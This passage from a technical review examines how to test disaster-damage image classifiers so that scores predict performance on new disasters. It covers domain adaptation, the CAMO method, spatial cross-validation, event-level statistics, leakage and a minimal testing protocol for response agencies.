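| Mean F1 for damage | Source-only | Adversarial adaptation | Trained on target labels |
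|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake to storm | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Storm to earthquake | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Same type of disaster | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Each of these is an average of four combinations. The printed F1 of 0.726 for adaptation from Ecuador to Nepal is inconsistent with its precision of 0.842 and recall of 0.840, so the table uses 0.841, calculated from those two values.

Models trained on earthquakes found only 36% to 48% of the photographs of storm damage, although 79% to 92% of the photographs they flagged did show damage. Li and colleagues say that a network trained on earthquake damage can fail to recognise damage from rain, floods and wind. This is an appearance shift, since the share of damage photographs is similar in all four disasters, at 52% to 62%. Adaptation recovered much of the missing recall, but it also made the network mistake some harmless pictures of water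 or wind for damage.

These F1 scores look better than they are, because labelling every photograph as damage would give about 0.72 in each row of the table. For Hurricane Matthew, doing so would give 0.76, higher than either adapted earthquake model (0.73 and 0.72), but its accuracy would be only 62%, compared with 69% and 71% for the adapted models. The Matthew test sets held only about 66 photographs, so small differences there mean little.

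The gap to the model trained on labelled target photographs may be smaller than it appears. The photographs come from the same four disasters as the severity collection in which Alam and colleagues found many copies. Any copies left in Li and colleagues' data would give that model an unfair advantage.

#### Can the difference between disasters predict the loss?

Li and colleagues also measured how different the disasters' photographs were, using the proxy A-distance:

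distance = 2(1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the error rate of a network trained to tell which of two disasters a photograph comes from. The distance is 2 if the network is always right and 0 if it does no better than guessing. An agency could calculate the distance on the first day of a new disaster because this requires no damage labels.

They find that the distances generally agree with the classification results, but in one comparison the model did better on the more distant disaster. The Ecuador model had an F1 of 0.85 in Nepal and only 0.50 on Typhoon Ruby, although the distance from Ecuador was 1.83 for Nepal and 1.64 for Ruby. A network can tell two earthquakes apart by clothing, vegetation or building style, even if the rubble looks much the same. The distance reflects all these differences, whether or not they affect the judgement of damage.

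In 2026, AlNaimi and colleagues trained 216 models to compare six methods on all pairs of four disasters, using photographs from Twitter. Their method combines a deeper network with adversarial training and the sliced distance described earlier. It improved F1 by up to 11.4% over the source-only model and consistently outperformed the older methods. Some of Li and colleagues' gains were larger, possibly because the deeper network already performed better before adaptation.

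### CAMO and disaster types left out of training

Adaptation needs photographs from the new disaster, and these may be scarce in the first hours. In *CAMO*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to build a model that works on a new type of disaster without training on any posts from it, an approach called domain generalization. The model uses both the photograph and the text to classify each post.

Its design assumes that every post contains two kinds of cue. A collapsed wall is a reason to label a post informative. Palm trees or a local hashtag may accompany that label in hurricane posts without being a reason for it, so they can become shortcuts. CAMO tries to separate the two in four steps:

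1. Pretrained networks turn the photograph and the text into features. Training pulls together the features of photographs and texts that have the same label.
2. The program blends the features and labels of pairs of posts from the same disaster type. A blend of 70% informative and 30% uninformative gets the label 0.7, which encourages gradual changes between classes.
3. The network splits the features into a "causal" part and an accompanying part, and predicts the label from the causal part alone.
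4. Adversarial training makes it hard to tell the disaster type from the causal part.

The last step removes clues to the disaster type, whether or not they are misleading. Water in a living room indicates a flood but is also good evidence of damage, so the training may weaken a useful clue. The training would also leave in place a misleading clue that is common to every disaster type, such as a television logo that often appears in informative posts but does not make them informative. If the share of informative posts differs between disaster types, features that predict the label well also help predict the type. Matching the features perfectly across types would then reduce accuracy, as in the example of the two Los Angeles fires.

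Ma and colleagues held out each of CrisisMMD's four disaster types in turn. The table gives accuracy in deciding whether a post is informative.

| Held-out type | Ordinary training (VGG and BERT) | CLMC | CMRF | CAMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.846 | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.867 |
| Hurricanes | 0.821 | 0.842 | 0.859 | 0.898 |
| Wildfires | 0.793 | 0.781 | 0.878 | 0.897 |
| Floods | 0.915 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.949 |
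| Mean | 0.844 | 0.861 | 0.891 | 0.903 |

The ordinary model combines image features from VGG with text features from BERT, a language model. CLMC and CMRF use CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions. CAMO's mean accuracy is 0.059 higher than ordinary training's but only 0.012 higher than CMRF's, and on earthquakes CAMO did worse than both CLIP-based methods in the table.

The pretrained network matters even more on DMD, where the task is to tell damage from no damage. Ordinary training averaged 0.701, CLMC 0.911 and CAMO 0.919. CLMC achieved nearly all of the improvement without CAMO's separation of cues, and Ma and colleagues attribute its advantage over the VGG-based models to stronger pretrained features. They also divided the harmless pictures by subject, such as food, cars or advertisements, and assigned each subject to one damage type. This makes the test somewhat artificial,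 because a held-out type combines unfamiliar damage with unfamiliar harmless pictures, while a real stream mixes all of these subjects.

Ma and colleagues also removed CAMO's components one at a time. Every removal lowered accuracy, but removing the shared image and text features or the blending lowered it most. CAMO's accuracy gain is therefore only partly evidence that separating causal cues works.

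These scores do not show how much the photographs contribute, because every model in the comparison also uses the text. A caption that mentions a collapsed school can determine the label even if the image classifier fails. Training and testing the same model on images alone, then on text alone, would show how much each contributes. Without that comparison, an accuracy of 0.903 is weak evidence of how well an agency could classify photographs that have no useful caption.

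### Live use and the 2023 earthquakes

Imran, Qazi and colleagues tested a system during Hurricane Dorian in 2019 (*Rapid Damage Assessment Using Social Media Images*, 2020). The system, run with a volunteer response organisation, processed about 280,000 images. Experts checked about 29,000 of them and found the system was right on 76%. This result is more realistic than a benchmark score, but, as in the Los Angeles tests, accuracy alone can't show how much damage the system found.

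*Detecting damaged buildings using real-time crowdsourced images and transfer learning* reports that its earthquake damage classifier performed well on new photographs from other locations and on Twitter images after the magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Turkey in 2020.

The much larger earthquakes in Turkey and Syria in February 2023 could provide a stronger test. Dar and colleagues collected and labelled 10,352 posts about them. Their classifier, CrisisSpot, combines text, images and information about users, and improved F1 over earlier methods by an average of 9.45% on CrisisMMD and 5.01% on the 2023 posts. These figures compare methods, so they don't measure how much accuracy a model trained on the 2017 disasters would lose on the 2023 posts. A tester could measure this loss for images by training a classifier on CrisisMMD, scoring it on the 2023 photographs, and comparing it with one trained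 on part of the 2023 collection.

One of CrisisSpot's inputs would be hard to use in such a test. It rates each user by

(informative posts − uninformative posts) / all posts

A user with a single post gets a rating of 1 if the post is informative and −1 if it is not. If the rating counts the post being classified, it reveals that post's label. In a new disaster, nobody has labelled the posts yet, so the rating would have to come from the user's posts about earlier events, and many eyewitnesses would have none.

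## How to build a test that predicts performance on the next disaster

A classifier's score depends on which images the tester keeps out of training. To predict performance on the next disaster, a tester needs test images that differ from the training images in roughly the ways that the next disaster's images will. Nobody knows those differences in advance, and each way of splitting the data covers only some of them.

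### Test designs from mild to severe

| Held out of training | Use that the test imitates | Shift that the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | Filling gaps in a map whose labels are spread over the whole area | Nearly everything that changes between events |
| Spatial blocks, such as one side of a town | Extending a map to the next district in the same satellite picture | New season, light, camera or hazard |
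| A whole event | Another disaster of a familiar type in a familiar region | New buildings or terrain, if other events from the region stay in training |
| A whole region | The first disaster in a country missing from the archive | A new hazard type or sensor |
| A whole hazard type | The first eruption for a model trained on storms and floods | A new region, if other disasters there stay in training |
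| Another dataset or sensor | Giving the model to an agency with its own images and labelling rules | Later changes, and new places if the datasets share events |
| All events after a cut-off date | Real use of a finished model | Hazards and regions that happen to be absent from the test period |

Scores don't always fall from one row to the next. The 2026 floods used to test the GEOID-Flood models happened after all the training images were taken, yet they were probably easier to map than the ordinary test set. Testing on later events is useful because their images didn't exist yet during pretraining or when the researchers made their choices, so they can't have influenced either. However, one year's events may not cover every type of disaster, since a year may bring six floods and no earthquake.

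Testing on another dataset usually changes the place, the camera and the labelling rule together. This is realistic, but it doesn't show which change caused any loss. A tester can find out by running several tests on the same model and comparing the scores. If F1 is 0.60 on new events from the same sensor and 0.45 on new events from another sensor, the change of sensor accounts for a drop of about 0.15, provided that the two sets of events are equally hard and follow the same labelling rule.

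Holding out one event at a time keeps the training set almost complete but needs a new training run for each event. Benson and Ecker considered the 19 runs this would take on xBD too demanding and held out three groups of disasters instead. Only the first group includes water damage, from a tsunami, although they write that every group includes wind, fire and water damage. Their average result therefore mostly reflects performance on wind and fire damage.

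### Why nearby test samples inflate the score

Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby places to be more alike than distant ones. Houses on the same street often share a builder, a roof type and a damage level. After a random split, most test houses have a close neighbour in the training set, so a model can score well by recognising the place.

*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how a random split can mislead testers with an imagined example of lizards that spread through a chain of islands from one starting point. Neighbouring islands have similar lizard populations and similar climates, so a model would use climate to predict the lizard populations even if climate had no effect on them. A random split can't reveal this mistake because the test islands follow the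 same pattern. Roberts and colleagues recommend block cross-validation, which divides the data by place, time or group and holds out each block in turn.

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Ploton, Mortier and colleagues measured how large the inflation can be. They predicted the mass of trees per hectare in central Africa from satellite and environmental data, using an inventory of 11.8 million trees. R² is the share of the variation in tree mass that the model explains.

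| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenths held out in turn | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 spatial clusters held out in turn | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the average | – | 82 |

They then removed all training data within a set distance of each test point. R² was 0.50 with no gap, about 0.15 with a gap of 50 kilometres and almost zero beyond 100 kilometres. A model given only map coordinates did about as well as the original model at every distance. The satellite and environmental data could also predict a point's location to within about 25 kilometres, so the original model had probably learned where each point was and what forests nearby were like.

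Image classifiers have the same problem. Kattenborn, Schiefer and colleagues trained a U-Net to outline tree species in drone images of 47 sites in Germany's Black Forest (*Spatially autocorrelated training and validation samples inflate performance assessment*, 2022). Compared with a test on whole sites left out of training, a random split overestimated F1 by 14.6% with 40 training sites and by 27.9% with ten. Flipping the training images and changing their colours did not significantly reduce the overestimate.

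The most similar image tiles were less than 20 metres apart, and some may have shown the same tree. But even distant tiles from one site were generally more alike than tiles from different sites, because they came from the same flight. Testing on spatial blocks cut from one satellite picture can therefore still overestimate performance on a new event.

### The case against spatial cross-validation

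Separating training and test data by distance can also make a model look worse than it is. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, tested this on a biomass map of part of the Amazon basin. They treated the map as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They drew 500 training points in three ways, repeated each draw 500 times and compared the error estimates.

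Ordinary random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training points were on a regular grid or at random locations, but too optimistic when they were clustered. Spatial cross-validation was too pessimistic in all three cases because it tested the model only far from its training data, while much of the mapped area was close to that data. A separate random sample of the whole area gave an unbiased estimate in every case.

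Roberts and colleagues warn that holding out blocks of data can remove whole types of environment from training, which forces a model to extrapolate more than it would in use. They also acknowledge that few studies have shown that the resulting error estimates are closer to the true error.

Kattenborn and colleagues point out that the accuracy of one map and the performance of a model in new places are separate questions. Wadoux and colleagues are right about map accuracy. An agency that wants to know how accurate its map of a town is should check a random sample of the town's buildings. The sample can include buildings that stand next to training buildings, because the map includes those easy cases too.

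For the second question, the agency needs to hold out whole events, because it can't draw a random sample from disasters that haven't happened. Disaster archives are also extremely clustered, and even Wadoux and colleagues found random cross-validation too optimistic on clustered data. Their criticism still matters when choosing what to hold out. An agency that works only in the Caribbean and has many labelled Caribbean storms should hold out one storm at a time, because holding out the whole region would make its estimate too pessimistic.

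### Counting events instead of pixels

The 19 floods that Kolluru and colleagues mapped with Prithvi cover about 76,800 square kilometres, or 85 million pixels. The 19 published F1 scores against the radar reference give these values:

mean = 0.606

standard deviation = √(Σ(F1ᵢ − 0.606)² / 18) = 0.190

standard error = 0.190 / √19 = 0.044

The standard error describes how much the mean would typically change with a different set of 19 floods. It gives a 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.70 for the mean. The interval for a single new flood is much wider, at 0.606 ± 2.10 × 0.190 × √(1 + 1/19), or from 0.20 to the maximum of 1. An agency therefore cannot tell from this interval whether the map of its next flood will be nearly useless or excellent.

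If every pixel were an independent test, the standard error of F1 would be only about 0.0001. But pixels in one flood share the same cloud, terrain and reference map, so their errors go together. The effective number of independent pixels is

N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where N is the number of pixels, m is the number per event and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two pixels in the same event. With 19 equally large floods and a ρ of 0.1, the 85 million pixels are worth about 190 independent ones. Images with 10-metre pixels would have nine times as many, but the effective number would still be about 190. Only more events can raise it substantially.

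Halving the standard error would take 76 floods. With five floods, a common number of held-out events, the standard error would be 0.085 and the 95% interval for the mean would be about ±0.24. These figures are optimistic because the team didn't choose the floods at random, and two of them, in Greece and Libya, came from the same storm.

Small samples also weaken conclusions about types of disaster. Among the 19 floods, mean F1 was 0.14 higher for river floods than for flash floods, but this difference has a standard error of about 0.15, so chance could easily explain it.

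A tester comparing two models should subtract their scores event by event, because some floods are hard for both. In the FloodPlanet comparison described earlier, the foundation model Clay beat a U-Net on ten floods, lost on eight and tied on one. If a coin toss decided each of the 18 untied floods, the split would be at least that uneven about four times in five.

### What can still distort a split by event

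A model can be trained without any image of the test event and still benefit from that event's labels. This usually happens when the tester uses those labels to choose between versions of the model. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and their F1 scores on the held-out event vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the ten will score about 0.08 above the average. A tester who reports that score claims an improvement that an agency without labels couldn't obtain.

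Choosing the threshold on the test event has a similar effect. In the lightly hit town from the first section, the ordinary classifier has an F1 of 0.47 and the more cautious one 0.62. A tester with labels from that town would choose the cautious one, but an agency with labels only from the hard-hit town would choose the ordinary one, which scored higher there, and get 0.47 in the lightly hit town.

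Extra information counts as a leak if an agency wouldn't have it on the first day of a disaster. The agency normally knows whether it faces a flood or an earthquake, so a model may use the hazard type. A method that receives the true share of damaged buildings has an unfair advantage, because the agency doesn't know that share yet. A model may also use unlabelled images of the new event if the agency will have them too, but the score then applies to a model adapted to that event.

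Overlap between pretraining data and test events is harder to check. Prithvi was pretrained on unlabelled images taken around the world between 2013 and 2024, and 17 of the 19 floods happened in that period. The pretraining data may include images of those places, or even of the floods themselves. F1 scores averaged 0.63 for those 17 floods, but were 0.39 and 0.44 for the other two, in Sri Lanka and Vietnam in November 2025. Two floods, both from tropical cyclones, are too few to show that overlap raised the scores, but the difference is a good reason to test foundation models on events that happened after their pretraining.

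Software repairs can also leak information. After each repair, Kolluru and colleagues reprocessed all the floods they had already evaluated to check that accuracy had not dropped. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the 19 floods used to test the system also influenced its development. Near-duplicate photographs and one fire listed under two names, both described earlier, can also put test material into the training data.

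Faulty reference labels can lower a good model's score. *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* (2026) shows a flood that continued under cloud, where annotators left it unmarked. Scoring against these labels would count a radar model's correct detections there as false positives. Users of a dataset often don't know about such gaps, and strong disagreement between models may be their only hint.

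### Checks that need no labels

Some warning signs are available before anyone has labelled the new event. One is the distance between the new images and the training images. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, measure it with a dissimilarity index:

DI = distance to the nearest training point / average distance between training points

The dissimilarity index (DI) of a new point is its distance to the nearest training point divided by the average distance between training points, calculated after all inputs are put on a common scale and weighted by their importance to the model. For example, if the training points are on average 4 units apart and a new point is 6 units from the nearest one, its DI is 1.5.

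To set a cut-off, they calculate the DI of every training point, measuring distance only to points in other cross-validation blocks. The area of applicability contains all new points with a DI below the 95th percentile of these values. According to *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software for assessing spatial models, the published version of the method instead sets the cut-off at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range.

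Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks. Inside the area of applicability, the prediction error differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average, for a quantity that ranged from 0 to 1 in their example. Outside the area, the prediction error was considerably higher. However, the models were random forests with 19 climate variables, a much simpler case than satellite images. Kattenborn and colleagues suggest first compressing each image into a short list of features, but they did not test whether distances between these features predict a classifier's errors.

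Inside the area of applicability, the cross-validation error should apply, but that error may be too high for the map to be good. If a model has an F1 of 0.40 on held-out events, we should expect about 0.40 there. The check can't detect a change in the labelling rule, because the images stay the same.

Uncertainty estimates can also warn that a prediction may be wrong. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation* (2025) reports that misclassified samples had higher uncertainty than correctly classified ones. This supports sending uncertain cases to an analyst first, but the pattern may not hold in an unfamiliar region. Meyer and Pebesma show why with a random forest, where uncertainty is measured by how much the decision trees disagree. Far from the training data, the forest's predictions became unreliable, but its trees disagreed no more than before.

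*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) measured the effects of lower image quality. The AUC in the table is the probability that a wrongly labelled pixel has higher uncertainty than a correctly labelled one.

| Images | F1 | AUC of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| Mild noise and blur | 0.517 | 0.648 |
| Strong noise and blur, lower resolution | 0.186 | 0.655 |

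Even when the model had largely failed, its uncertainty predicted its errors better than chance. But the AUC was almost the same for the mild and strong shifts, although F1 was far lower for the strong one. Uncertainty can therefore help find the worst parts of a map, but it does not show whether the whole map is usable. Artificial noise and blur also mimic the effects of a poor camera better than those of moving to a city with unfamiliar roofs.

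Real floods provide direct evidence on fragmentation, the patch count described earlier. It averaged 4.4 on the seven maps with an F1 of at least 0.7 and 15.4 on the five below 0.5. Myanmar, at 30.1, raised the second average considerably. The other four poor maps averaged about 11.7, the same as the seven maps with an F1 between 0.5 and 0.7. Fragmentation therefore separated good maps from the rest, but apart from Myanmar it did not separate mediocre maps from poor ones. This fits the advice of Kolluru and colleagues to check any map with a value above 5 against other data.

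How fragmented a map looks can mislead, because a scattered flood can produce a fragmented map that is correct and a large cloud shadow can produce a smooth patch that is entirely wrong. Before relying on such a check, a tester should set its warning level on some held-out events and try it on others. The number of events limits this test too. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a correlation between the warning sign and F1 has to exceed about 0.46 with 19 events and 0.88 with five.

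### A minimal protocol for a response agency

1. Write down the regions, hazards, sensors and labelling rule for which the agency needs the model, and choose the matching test design from the table above.
2. Hold out whole events in turn. Keep related material together, such as duplicate photographs or two areas hit by the same storm. Reserve the most recent events for one final test.
3. Choose the model version, threshold and image processing using only training events. Then freeze them and run the final test once.
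4. Report precision, recall, F1 and the damage share for every event, along with the mean, the standard deviation and the worst result. Compare each score with those from labelling everything damaged and everything intact.
5. Use the held-out events to set warning levels for distance, uncertainty or fragmentation.
6. When a disaster strikes, run these checks first. Then have analysts label a random sample of the buildings that the model flagged and another of those it did not. If these labels go into adapting the model, draw a new sample to score it.
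7. Decide before the disaster which scores justify releasing the map. The World Food Programme experts mentioned earlier considered an F1 below 0.6 unacceptable.

Suppose the model flags 1,000 of 10,000 buildings. Analysts check 200 of the flagged buildings and find that 140 are damaged, so precision is about 0.70, give or take 0.06. They also check 200 of the 9,000 unflagged buildings and find four damaged, which suggests about 180 missed buildings and a recall of 700 / 880, or 0.80. With only four cases, the 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 50 to 450, which puts recall between 0.61 and 0.93. If the analysts checked 1,000 unflagged buildings and found 20 damaged, the range would narrow to between 0.72 and 0.86. Most of the checking should therefore go into unflagged buildings. Analysts who work from the same satellite image as the model will also miss damage that is invisible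 from above, so they should also inspect some of the sample on the ground.
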